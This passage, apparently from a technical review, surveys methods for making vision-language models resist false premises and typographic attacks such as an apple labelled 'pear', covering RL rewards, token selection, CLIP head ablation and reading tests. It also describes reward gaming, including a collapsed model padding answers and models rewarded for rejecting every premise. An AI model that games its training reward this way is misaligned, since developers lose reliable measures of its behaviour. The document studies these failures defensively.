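| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.00 | 50.00 | 42.83 ± 0.78 | 31.27 ± 2.03 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.55 | 59.95 | 32.78 ± 0.74 | 16.78 ± 4.30 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 47.95 | 37.35 | 32.02 ± 0.69 | 20.45 ± 5.09 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.55 | 69.50 | 70.33 ± 0.74 | 57.18 ± 18.07 |

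Reinforcement learning gave the lowest average rate for every model, but its results varied much more from run to run. For LLaVA-NeXT, the gap between the methods is 11.6 points and both spreads are small, so chance is unlikely to explain it. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the gap is the same size but the spread is 5.1 points. With the Llama judge, which Zhang and colleagues also used for scoring, that model's rate was 28.6% after fine-tuning and 23.5% after reinforcement learning, with a spread of 5.6 points for the latter. The advantage for Qwen2-VL-7B is therefore much less certain. A developer who does only one run could easily get a result several points worse than the average.

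The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning doesn't fully isolate the effect of the method. Supervised fine-tuning used 10,000 examples, while reinforcement learning used only 1,000 because longer training made models collapse. Reinforcement learning also used a learning rate about twice as high. Its better results with a tenth of the examples are still impressive, although each example takes more compute because the model has to write answers and a judge has to score them.

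The instruction helped LLaVA-NeXT a lot but made the smaller Qwen model much worse. It made almost no difference to GPT-4o, which hallucinated on 57% of the questions with or without it.

Both kinds of training worked best when the question mentioned an absent object. After reinforcement learning, LLaVA-NeXT accepted 22% of false objects, 40% of false attributes and 56% of false relationships. For Qwen2-VL-7B the figures were 14%, 26% and 40%. Checking whether an object is present is apparently easier than checking its attributes or its relationships to other objects.

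### Collapse and losses on other tasks

A model's hallucination rate can fall even when the model is broken, as InstructBLIP shows. About 300 episodes into reinforcement learning, its answers jumped to the maximum length of 128 tokens and its reward reached its lowest point. When asked about the fish's fins, it filled all 128 tokens by repeating that the photo did not show any fish.

A judge that checks only for invented details would rarely penalize such an answer. InstructBLIP's average hallucination rate fell by 13 points, but the GPT judge's score for overall answer quality also fell, from 1.85 to 1.48 out of 4. The other models trained more steadily. Most of LLaVA-NeXT's improvement came early. Its hallucination rate was 63.9% after 2,000 episodes, 28.5% after 10,000 and 25.6% after 100,000.

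Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on nine general benchmarks, including OCRBench, a test of reading. The losses varied widely between models. InstructBLIP lost about half its score on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, after supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, it lost about three-quarters of its scores on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and on MM-Vet, which combines several skills. Qwen2-VL-7B changed little on most benchmarks, and LLaVA-1.5-7B changed even less. LLaVA-NeXT improved on HallusionBench, a test of misleading pictures and questions, after either kind of training.

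### Rewarding a model for always saying no

All the MMMC questions in this comparison have a false premise, so a model could earn most of the rewards by always answering "The image does not contain that". A model that did this would do badly on the general benchmarks, but they might not detect a milder tendency to reject questions that resemble the training data.

A later version of MMMC, with 40,000 items, adds the missing controls by pairing each conflict question with an ordinary question about the same image. In *CAER*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026) used the dataset's 4,000 test items to examine six open models that had received no conflict training. The table shows three of them. A correction means the model noticed the false premise and answered in line with the picture.

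| Measure | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premises accepted | 73.95% | 32.55% | 33.50% |
| False premises corrected | 22.40% | 63.40% | 62.35% |
| Ordinary questions answered correctly | 69.70% | 72.50% | 74.30% |
| Ordinary questions wrongly refused | 0.50% | 1.25% | 0.85% |
| Both questions right for the same image | 15.15% | 46.45% | 47.25% |

Newer models did better but still accepted about a third of the false premises. Wrongful refusals were rare, and a developer could use their rate as a baseline to check for overcorrection after training.

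The last row also helps explain the mistakes. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 72.5% of the ordinary questions and corrected 63.4% of the false premises. If these results were independent, it would get both right on 0.725 × 0.634, or 46.0%, of the images. The actual figure was 46.45%, and the other models were similarly close. If the model failed mainly because some pictures were hard to see, its failures on the two questions would tend to occur together. The near-independence therefore supports Liu and colleagues' view that the main problem is in how models use visual evidence. Their remedy leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains a small detector to compare the question with the image and choose one of two learned prefixes, which steer the model towards answering or correcting.

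Training on questions with both true and false premises avoids rewarding a model for rejecting every premise. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both kinds, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The rewards covered the format, the answer and the quality of the written reasoning. The model's accuracy in judging premises rose from 75.9% to 79.5% overall, from 84.0% to 86.2% among premises it called false, and from 70.9% to 74.9% among those it called true.

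These gains are modest, and it's unclear how much reinforcement learning added because there is no separate result for supervised fine-tuning. One of the 13 kinds of premise concerns writing in the image, so a question might misquote a sign. That tests whether the model reads the sign correctly, not whether it relies on the sign when the sign conflicts with a visible object.

### Measuring how much the image helps

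The MMMC reward depends only on the answer. A visual-grounding objective adds a preference for answers that depend on the image. One way to measure this dependence is visual information gain, which *Focusing Where Vision Matters* introduced in February 2026. For an image x, a question q and a target answer a, it is

gain = L(a | q) − L(a | x, q)

L is the answer's average loss per token, and a heavily blurred copy of the picture is used in place of having no image. The gain is positive when the sharp picture makes the target answer more likely and negative when it makes it less likely. Since perplexity is e raised to the power L, the gain is also the logarithm of the ratio of the perplexity with the blurred picture to the perplexity with the sharp one.

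In one of the paper's examples, the answer is "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl." The gain was 0.923 when the picture matched, 0.409 when it showed a cat that wasn't white, and −0.520 when it showed a dog. The same subtraction works for single tokens. In the training data for LLaVA-1.5, the word "black" had a gain of 6.08. The word "a" had a gain of only 0.03, because a model can usually predict it from the surrounding words.

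The method uses these scores to select data for supervised fine-tuning. It keeps the 70% of image examples with the highest gains and, in those examples, computes the loss only on tokens whose gain reaches the same threshold. The other tokens stay in the input as context. This reduced the number of tokens contributing to the loss from 58.6 million to 38.5 million for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and to 12.1 million for the 13B version. Scoring the data took about six hours on eight consumer graphics cards, and later training runs can reuse the scores.

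The next table shows accuracy on everyday photographs with and without a false description in the prompt.

| Model | Training | No false text | False text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ordinary | 77.9% | 32.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Selected examples and tokens | 78.2% | 42.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Ordinary | about 80% | 36.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Selected examples and tokens | about 81% | 42.9% |

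The smaller model's 10-point gain is useful because the developer doesn't have to create any conflict examples. A training-free method that compares outputs with and without a clear image as the model writes its answer raised the same model's accuracy only to 33.5%. Even after selective training, false text cut the model's accuracy by nearly half.

Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on the best 70% of examples gave an MMBench score of 57.6, which rose to 66.3 when the method also selected tokens. The model scored 56.0 with a random 70% of examples and 65.5 with all the data.

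The filter could discard conflict examples that a developer adds to the data. Suppose the question is "What is this?" and the picture shows the apple labelled "pear". With the picture blurred beyond recognition, the model gives "apple" a probability of 0.3 because apples are common. With the sharp picture, the label lowers that probability to 0.2. The gain is ln(0.2 / 0.3), or about −0.41, which is below the threshold of −0.021 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The filter would discard the example because the label misleads the model, but the developer included it for that same reason. The developer should therefore exempt conflict examples from the selection.

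### Comparing intact and masked images

In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a model's answers depend more on the image. They first examined 200 mistakes by a model trained with GRPO, the usual method, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group. They attributed 67% of the mistakes to misperceiving the image, such as matching a length to the wrong side of a triangle.

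Their method, PAPO, hides a random 60% of the image patches and compares how likely the model finds its own written response o with the intact and the masked picture. Training maximises

ordinary objective + γ × KL[π(o | x, q) ‖ π(o | x_masked, q)]

The KL divergence grows as the model's output depends more on the hidden patches, and γ sets its weight in the objective. The full method also discourages the model from becoming too uncertain, whether or not the patches are hidden.

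Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 49.9% over nine test scores when trained with PAPO, compared with 47.9% with GRPO. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 61.7% with PAPO and 58.8% with GRPO. About three-fifths of the 7B model's gain came from one counting test, where its score rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Wang and colleagues also report a 17.5% relative gain for the 7B model over DAPO, another reinforcement learning method, but this overstates PAPO's advantage because the DAPO model collapsed late in training.

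The added term can also cause a collapse, since a model can keep increasing the divergence without giving better answers. The 3B model had its best average with γ at 0.02, but its average fell to 34.4% at 0.04. A collapsed 7B model filled its reasoning with unrelated words. Larger models were more sensitive, and so were models given a completely black image instead of a partly masked one. With a black image, the term rewards the model for reacting to the presence of an image, whatever the image shows.

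PAPO's results show that dependence on the image can help with geometry, counting and similar tasks. None of the tests used misleading text, so it is unclear whether this dependence also reduces text dominance.

### Withholding credit from misread details

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also reward misreadings when an image contains a lot of text. A model can misread several numbers in a chart and still correctly identify the largest industry. The reward then reinforces every token of the response, including the wrong numbers.

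*GRIT* (Cho, Bae and colleagues, 2026) measured how often correct answers come with visual mistakes, using 600 correct responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On tasks that required reasoning about text-heavy images, 35.3% of the correct responses contained a visual mistake. The rate was only 4.7% when the task was to find a single value in such an image, because misreading that value usually makes the answer wrong.

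GRIT is meant to identify the misread details from the model's attention. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 attention heads, which are parallel components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. GRIT first selects the 50 heads that attend most to the image, and then the five whose attention moves around the image most as the model generates text.

For each token of a correct response, GRIT uses these heads to calculate attention mass, which is the total attention to image patches, and entropy, which measures how widely that attention is spread. From the half of the tokens with the lowest mass, it selects the 50% with the highest entropy and masks their gradients, so they have no influence on the current update. This removes roughly a quarter of the tokens, though GRIT always keeps punctuation, mathematical symbols and format tags. The model isn't penalised for the masked tokens, so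 misidentifying the words it misread does limited damage.

GRIT also adds an attention reward for whole responses. If M is the average mass and E the average entropy, the response's score is

s = log M − log E

Training standardises the scores within each group of responses and converts them to values between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. Incorrect responses get an attention reward of zero. Suppose a group has two responses, both correct. One has a mass of 0.4 and an entropy of 2, and the other has a mass of 0.2 and an entropy of 3. Their scores are −1.61 and −2.71, which become attention rewards of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the response with more focused attention on the image gets more credit.

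The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two tests of reasoning about text in images. Cho and colleagues built the second, GRIT-Bench, by turning 2,855 text-based questions about tables and documents into image questions.

| Training | OCR-Reasoning | GRIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58% | 66.0% |
| GRPO | 18.99% | 63.9% |
| DAPO | 19.55% | 64.7% |
| DAPO, masking random tokens | 19.46% | 62.4% |
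| DAPO, masking the tokens GRIT would keep | 17.49% | 59.0% |
| DAPO, masking the tokens GRIT selects | 24.04% | 74.9% |
| Full GRIT, with the attention reward | 25.54% | 77.7% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model slightly worse on both tests, while GRIT improved it considerably. The result for random tokens is good evidence that attention identifies something useful. The result for masking the tokens GRIT would keep is harder to interpret, because doing so removes about three times as many tokens.

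A measure of how faithfully the written reasoning matched the source text also rose on GRIT-Bench, from 77.6% to 83.5%. The method also worked on the newer Qwen3-VL-4B, raising its OCR-Reasoning score from 32.3% to 36.0%, compared with 32.0% under GRPO. Training took 29% longer than with GRPO. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that attention is an imperfect guide to whether a token is grounded in the image.

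### Attention to the image is not attention to the object

These grounding objectives assume that a model should rely more on the image. That makes sense when the false text is in the prompt, but it doesn't help a model choose between an apple and a false label on it, because both are in the image. A model that wrongly follows the label is still using the image. *QuISE* (2026) describes typographic attacks as exploiting models' tendency to treat writing in an image as evidence.

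PAPO's added term can reward a model equally for following the label or the fruit. Suppose a model sees the apple labelled "pear" and gives "pear" a probability of 0.6, "apple" 0.2 and all other answers together 0.2. With the picture masked, the probabilities become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The term rewards the KL divergence between these two distributions, which is about 0.39. A second model that follows the fruit, with the probabilities of "apple" and "pear" swapped in both cases, has the same divergence.

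Rewarding correct answers can train a model to rely on the object rather than the text written on it when the training data include conflicts between the two. If an image shows an apple labelled "pear" and the question is "What is this?", the answer "pear" gets no reward for correctness, and in GRIT it gets no attention reward either. Without such conflicts, the right answer often comes from reading, and a grounding objective may strengthen the model's reliance on written words. GRIT's main gains came from tasks where reading gives the answer. On such tasks, its attention reward would favour a response that concentrated on the word "pear", provided that the final answer was correct.

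Selection by visual information gain has a similar effect. For LLaVA-1.5, it kept 98.4% of the examples from OCR-VQA and 92.6% of those from TextVQA, two datasets with questions about writing in images. It kept only 44.2% of the examples from GQA, where the questions are mostly about objects and their relationships. The model trained on the selected examples gave a larger share of its attention to image patches in every layer, but those include patches that show words. Its better accuracy with false typed descriptions is therefore little reason to expect that it will better resist false labels in images.

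*Dyslexify* distinguishes visual evidence about written words from visual evidence about objects, though in CLIP rather than in an assistant. It traced information about written words to particular attention heads in the later half of the vision encoder. Switching off those heads makes its modified CLIP models resist misleading words, while lowering accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures by less than 1%. An encoder's response to a word is therefore at least partly separable from its response to an object. But the fix works by suppressing information about text, and the paper recommends the modified models for uses where manipulation is a greater concern than losing text recognition.

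A training objective can make the distinction by specifying where the model should attend. Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*, used a reward of this kind in an optional stage of reinforcement learning. If A is the region that the model attends to and T is the marked target region, the reward is

½ × (overlap of A and T / size of A + overlap of A and T / size of T)

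Yang and colleagues designed their method for visual reasoning. It combines the usual reward for a correct answer with a reward for attending to the right part of the image. Even strong attention elsewhere earns no reward.

When a question is about a labelled fruit, the developer should cut the label out of the target region. Suppose the box around an apple covers 100 patches, and the label covers 10 of them. If the whole box is the target, a model that attends only to the label gets a reward of ½ × (10/10 + 10/100), or 0.55, although it has ignored the fruit. Cutting out the label reduces that reward to zero. For the question "What does the label say?", the label should be the target instead.

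Masking the fruit and the label separately can make the same distinction. The next table gives illustrative probabilities that a model answers "apple" when asked "What is this?" about an apple labelled "pear".

| Model | Intact picture | Fruit covered | Label covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the label | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Follows the fruit | 95% | 10% | 95% |

Covering the fruit lowers the probability by 85 points for the model that follows the fruit but does not lower it for the other model. A loss that rewarded this drop would encourage a model to rely on the fruit, much like the image pairs with matching labels in preference training. Masking random patches mixes the effect of hiding the fruit with that of hiding the label.

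Wang and colleagues found that masking the most prominent objects worked less well than masking random patches, which is some reason for caution. They suggest that hiding whole objects led the model to attend to every object indiscriminately. Their training questions didn't involve labels that conflicted with objects, though, so the result may not apply here. A developer could test both kinds of mask on labelled objects, with questions about both the fruit and the word so that a model can't succeed by ignoring either.

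## Retraining the vision encoder alone

A developer can retrain only the vision encoder instead of fine-tuning the language model on conflict examples. The encoder is far smaller, and text in an image has to pass through it, so retraining it might stop the error before it reaches the language model. Typed text bypasses the encoder, so this method can help only when the conflicting text is in the image.

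Most of this work has been on CLIP, because many assistants use its vision encoder or a close relative. CLIP also has a second encoder for captions. Training pulls the vector for each image towards the vector for its caption. To classify a photograph with vector x, CLIP compares x with one caption vector w for each class:

p(class i | image) = exp(cos(w_i, x) / τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(w_j, x) / τ)

Here cos measures how closely two vectors point the same way, and τ is a small number that CLIP learns in training. Suppose τ is 0.01, and an image of an apple labelled "pear" has a similarity of 0.25 to "a photo of an apple" and 0.27 to "a photo of a pear". With only those two captions, CLIP gives "pear" a probability of 88%. The label can therefore change the answer by moving the image's vector only slightly.

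CLIP's training data helps explain why a written word changes the image's vector. In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found writing in about 40% of their 1.1 billion captioned images, which came mostly from the web. A CLIP model trained on the full set had a lower loss on ordinary batches than on batches of images without writing, apparently because captions were easier to match when the image contained words.

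### Averaging the old and new weights

An early repair was PAINT, which Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, designed to fix one weakness of CLIP while protecting its other abilities. They first fine-tuned the vision encoder on SUN397, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene, after a program had printed a wrong scene name on each picture. They kept the caption encoder frozen. Then they averaged the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

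patched weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

If a weight was 0.8 before fine-tuning and 0.4 afterwards, an α of 0.5 makes it 0.6. To choose α, Ilharco and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one with the best average accuracy on two held-out sets. One set tested the new task and the other tested an ability they wanted to protect, usually classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs. This method needs only one round of fine-tuning, whereas a developer who adjusts the learning rate or stops training early has to train again for each setting.

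Averaging works because most of the gain comes early on the path from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, and most of the damage comes late. This isn't obvious in advance, since a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. When Ilharco and colleagues used the method to teach a large CLIP model to read house numbers, the halfway average raised accuracy from 58.6% to 97.5% and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 75.3%. Using the fully fine-tuned weights added about half a point on house numbers and lowered ImageNet accuracy by at least two more points.

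To test whether the repair worked against misleading text, the researchers wrote wrong names on sticky notes, stuck them on objects and took 110 photographs. One showed an artichoke labeled "pineapple". None of the objects or written names were SUN397 categories, and the handwriting looked quite different from the printed fonts used in training. The large model's accuracy on the photographs rose by 41 percentage points, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. The test was easy in one respect, because CLIP had to choose only between the object and the written word. Larger models were more easily misled before the repair, but they also improved more.

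### A learned projection and a learned word

Other researchers did not change the encoder's weights. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) trained a projection, a matrix that multiplies CLIP's output vectors, to separate what a picture shows from what is written in it. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, changed only the captions. They trained the vector for one made-up word and inserted that word before every class name, so "a photo of a dog" became "a photo of a [new word] dog".

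The training loss for the new word has two parts:

L = defence loss + 3 × identity loss

The defence loss is the usual classification loss on pictures with a wrong name printed on them. The identity loss uses the same pictures without the printed names, and penalises any change in CLIP's class probabilities when the new word is added to the captions.

Azuma and Matsui compared the three repairs on a smaller CLIP model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on ten ordinary image sets, the same ten with wrong names printed on the pictures, and three sets of real photographs with handwritten labels.

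| Repair | Ordinary pictures | Printed wrong names | Real photographs with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.55 | 34.59 | 46.82 |
| Learned projection | 49.50 | 37.44 | 63.61 |
| PAINT | 59.63 | 49.93 | 55.00 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91 | 44.20 | 64.52 |

The projection did well on real photographs but lost 12 points on ordinary pictures. PAINT gained most on printed names, which resemble its training data, but only 8 points on real photographs, far below the 41 points in the original test. The gap could be due to Azuma and Matsui using a smaller model, different training pictures and a fixed α of 0.35, and making CLIP choose among all the object and label names in each set instead of just two.

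Defense-Prefix had the best balance here, and it also works for object detectors that compare image regions with captions. It raised one detector's score on the COCO test set by 16 points when wrong names were printed on the pictures, without lowering its score on ordinary pictures. But it can't help a typical assistant, which uses CLIP's vision encoder and discards the caption encoder, because there is no caption in which to insert the new word.

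### Pretraining without written words

Cao and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by changing CLIP's original training data. They trained four models for the same number of steps: one on all 1.1 billion images, one on the 0.7 billion without detectable writing, one on all the images with the writing blurred, and a control on a random 0.7 billion.

For the test, they added a wrong class name to each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, choosing the class that CLIP most often confused with the correct one. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

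| Training images | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet with wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion | 68.66 | 35.73 |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.18 | 35.72 |
| 1.1 billion with writing blurred | 68.34 | 45.78 |
| 0.7 billion without writing | 70.77 | 68.78 |

Removing pictures with writing from the training data almost eliminated the effect of the wrong names and improved accuracy on ordinary pictures. In a larger model, the advantage on ordinary pictures shrank to 0.3 points, but accuracy on pictures with wrong names was still much higher, at 74.55% compared with 41.50% for the model trained on everything.

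Blurring worked much less well, possibly because the text detector misses some words. If it finds one sign in a street scene and overlooks another, blurring leaves the second sign legible, while filtering removes the whole picture. Cao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

They acknowledge that their model may lose the ability to read, but they didn't measure the loss. They argue that a separate text-recognition program should do the reading. That could work for an assistant if the program passed the words to the language model as text, but the false label would then reach the model that way instead of through the vision encoder. Pretraining also took a lot of compute, using 256 of Google's TPU chips, whereas PAINT starts from a model that has already been trained.

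### Switching off the heads that respond to writing

Later methods need no fine-tuning. They find the attention heads in CLIP's vision encoder that respond to writing and switch them off. In each layer, the heads move information between the image patches and a class token, an extra vector that summarizes the whole image. CLIP uses the final class token to compare the image with captions.

*Dyslexify* first located the layers where information about written words enters the class token, the encoder's summary of the image. The researchers trained simple classifiers on this token at every layer, some to name the object and others to name the word printed over it. Accuracy on objects rose gradually across the layers, while accuracy on words stayed low through the early layers, then climbed steeply in the second half of the network and passed 99% by the end.

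They then gave each head a score, the share of the class token's attention to image patches that falls on patches with writing:

score = attention to patches with writing / attention to all patches

The method switches off one head at a time, starting with the highest-scoring head, and measures accuracy on pictures with and without misleading words. It turns a head back on if switching it off doesn't improve accuracy on pictures with misleading words. The search ends when accuracy on clean pictures would fall by a full point or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement. The method switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and no more than about a tenth of the heads in any model.

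Across five sizes of CLIP, accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures with wrong names rose by 16.74 to 22.06 percentage points, with the small loss on clean pictures mentioned earlier. Gains on real photographs with wrong labels ranged from 9 to 31 points. The method also helped a CLIP model that classifies skin lesions, a task that requires little reading. Its accuracy on one set of lesion pictures with misleading words rose from 62.1% to 81.4%, with no loss on the clean versions.

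Retraining the vision encoder alone makes the models worse at reading. The researchers gave the models cropped pictures of single words and asked them to pick the right word from a list. The table shows accuracy in per cent with the shorter lists.

| CLIP model, smallest to largest | Original | Heads switched off |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 63.5 | 51.3 |
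| ViT-G | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8 | 54.5 |

The two smallest models lost about half their clean ImageNet accuracy, but they did better on ordinary object tests than that drop might suggest. Clean ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a repair is harmless.

A much simpler defence worked better against misleading words. The researchers ran a text detector on each picture and blurred any text it found before passing the picture to CLIP. On ImageNet-100 with wrong names, this beat switching off heads by 1.7 to 10.8 points across all five models and changed clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points. However, it adds a detection step for every picture and also removes the words.

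### Finding the heads faster

In 2026 the search for these heads became much quicker. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, looked at what a head passes on from each patch as well as where it attends. Let A_j be the head's attention to patch j, v_j the vector it takes from that patch, and u a direction in which to measure that vector. The effect of paying slightly more attention to patch j is

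A_j × (v_j · u − F)

where F is the attention-weighted average of v · u over all the patches. The effect is positive if patch j contributes more than average in that direction. Liu and colleagues drew many random directions for each head, added words to pictures at known positions, and calculated how much of the positive effect came from patches with writing. They switched off heads whose average score was unusually high for their layer. The search used 1,280 pictures and took less than a minute for each model on one graphics processor. The search in *Dyslexify* took over an hour for the smallest model, though it used far more pictures than it needed.

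The next table compares accuracy in per cent, averaged over five CLIP models. The first three sets are real photographs with handwritten labels, and Ilharco and colleagues made the third.

| Method | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT photographs | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | about 81 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 81.4 |
| *Dyslexify* | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 81.0 |
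| Random directions | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 81.0 |

The new method had the highest average on all three sets of photographs, but *Dyslexify* did better with ViT-L on two of them.

In a follow-up, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, the same group (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random directions with learned ones by training a small network to break each head's output into features. Some features responded to similar-looking pictures, such as mallards. Others responded to pictures that had nothing in common except their writing, and the group switched off heads full of these features. With the same scoring idea as before, average accuracy was 70.8% on RTA-100 and 71.6% on the PAINT photographs, slightly below the results for random directions, so the extra training didn't clearly help.

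The follow-up also introduced a version that switches off a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text. This cut the worst-case loss on clean pictures from 2.9 points to 0.4 and kept most of the protection. But it doesn't solve the reading problem. The heads respond strongly to writing, so the method tends to switch them off in pictures that someone might want an assistant to read. A clean test set with little writing won't show this.

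### The repaired encoder inside an assistant

These large gains are for CLIP on its own and may not carry over to an assistant. CLIP classifies a picture from the class token, while assistants such as LLaVA also use the vectors for individual patches. *Dyslexify* warns that information about the written word may still reach an assistant's language model, because the method stops the selected heads from writing to the class token but leaves what they write to the patches unchanged. PAINT has a related weakness because its fine-tuning loss depends on CLIP's summary of the picture and does not directly train the patch vectors to favour the object over the label.

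Liu and colleagues tested their random-direction method inside seven assistants without retraining the language models. Because many assistants have no class token, the researchers used the first image patch instead when searching for heads, then removed the selected heads' output from every patch. They measured accuracy on the multiple-choice part of Waseda and colleagues' RIO-Bench, which has questions about objects in pictures that contain false words. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the three levels of difficulty.

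| Assistant | Original encoder | Heads switched off | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.95 | 63.92 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.11 | 71.69 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 64.98 | 66.11 | 1.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.24 | 58.47 | 0.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.07 | 53.08 | 0.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 44.35 | 46.07 | 1.7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 48.24 | 49.78 | 1.5 |

These gains are tiny compared with the 7.7 to 36.1 points that the same method added for CLIP, though the paper calls them substantial. The two InternVL models got almost no benefit.

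There are several plausible reasons, which the experiment can't separate. Patches that contain the label still carry the shapes of its letters, and the language model may read them without the missing heads. Developers train modern assistants heavily on documents, which may spread the ability to read over more of the encoder. Qwen3-VL also takes features from several levels of the encoder, so some information can leave before it reaches a head that the method has switched off. And if the language model recognises both the apple and the word "pear" but answers with the word, the fault lies outside the encoder.

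Removing a few heads from the encoder changed accuracy on the clean pictures by between −0.3 and +0.6 points, so a language model can tolerate that change without further training. The same might be true of a small change from weight averaging, but Ilharco and colleagues didn't test a patched encoder in an assistant with a language model. An encoder trained from scratch on pictures without writing would produce vectors that don't match those of the old encoder, so the developer would have to retrain at least the connector, and probably the language model too. Cao and colleagues didn't put their encoder in an assistant, so the size of any benefit there is unknown.

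### When the letters no longer reach the language model

Retraining the encoder alone cannot adapt its output to the question, because the encoder computes E(x) from the image x and never receives the question q. It produces the same vectors whether the user asks "What is this?" or "What does the label say?".

Suppose a repair removes writing so thoroughly that an apple labelled "pear" and the same apple labelled "plum" produce identical vectors. Then, for any question and any answer a,

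p(a | apple labelled "pear", q) = p(a | apple labelled "plum", q)

If retraining removes the letters from the vision encoder's output and the two labels are equally common, no language model can name the right label more than half the time, however much it is trained. The same limit applies to identifying the contents of a closed jar and to judging whether a label matches the fruit. Weaker retraining that leaves the letters legible avoids this limit, but the language model can then still treat a false label as true.

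The measured cases lie between these extremes. In CLIP, switching off attention heads cut word recognition by 8 to 30 points, depending on the model and the length of the word list. The results for the seven assistants come from questions about objects, so they don't show how much reading ability those assistants lost.

Software could get around this limit by choosing the encoder's behaviour after seeing the question. It could switch heads off for "What is this?" and back on for "What does the label say?", since switching them off leaves the weights intact. It could apply blurring selectively too. This approach depends on recognising the kind of question correctly, and it fails for "Does the label fit?", because answering that requires both recognising the fruit and reading the word.

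A developer who uses PAINT could also protect the encoder's reading ability by adding word-reading questions to the held-out tests used to choose α. An α chosen only for ImageNet and misleading labels may damage reading without lowering either score. Ilharco and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on nine tasks together, including house-number recognition, and its average accuracy was within about half a percentage point of that of separate models for each task. Training the encoder on misleading labels and word reading together might therefore preserve both skills.

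A developer can also train the encoder in place by freezing the connector and the language model, giving the assistant conflict examples with both kinds of question, and using the errors in its answers to adjust the encoder. This trains the encoder to make the fruit easier to recognise while keeping the word readable. The frozen language model must still use the right evidence for each question, so this training would do little for a model that already gets clear information about the apple but answers from the label anyway.

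## Checking whether the model can still read documents and scenes

A model trained to disregard false labels can get worse at reading for several reasons, and a lower score on a reading test doesn't show which one applies. The model may no longer recognise the letters, or it may recognise them but not use them in its answer. It may also use the text when nothing else is available, but otherwise give it too little weight even when it is correct. The repair depends on the cause. Failure to recognise letters usually means that the vision encoder has changed too much, while giving correct text too little weight suggests that too many of the labels in the training data were false.

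### Telling the three kinds of damage apart

No single test separates the three, but the pattern across three tests does.

| Damage | Copying out words | Questions about documents and signs | Correct text beside weak visual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't recognise letters | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| It recognises them but doesn't use them | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| It distrusts correct text | Passes | Mostly passes | Fails |

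The copying test should use text that the model can't guess. A model that can't read the label on an apple may still guess "apple", and it may turn a misspelt "paer" into "pear" without having read every letter. A random string such as "PX47" avoids both problems.

The document and scene questions should have answers that appear only in the image's text, such as the total on a receipt or the platform number on a station sign. If a model can copy out the total but gives a wrong answer to "How much did this cost?", the text is reaching the language model and the error occurs after that point.

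Distrust shows up when the writing is right and the picture alone isn't enough, as with a closed jar of pears or a blurred pear with the right label. The tester asks the same questions with and without the text:

benefit of correct text = accuracy with it − accuracy without it

If this benefit shrinks after training but the model still copies text as well as before, it has probably learned to distrust text. The same subtraction also measures the benefit of true descriptions typed into the prompt.

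Sun and colleagues used a version of the copying test on models that had received no conflict training. They asked each model to copy out the text in an image, then gave it the copied text as a new typed question. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 31% of the grade-school mathematics problems from images and 95% from its own copied text. It could evidently read the problems, so its low score from images was not due to an inability to read them.

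Failing this two-step test is harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 97% of the same problems directly from images but only 68% from its own copies, so it could read the images, and something went wrong either in the copying or in passing the copy to the second step. Across models and tasks, the copying error rate correlated only weakly (0.238) with accuracy from images. Sun and colleagues suggest that a few mistakes in important places, such as an operator in a sum, matter more than the overall error rate. A developer therefore can't rely on copying accuracy instead of testing the tasks that users need.

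### Scanned documents after training on false typed text

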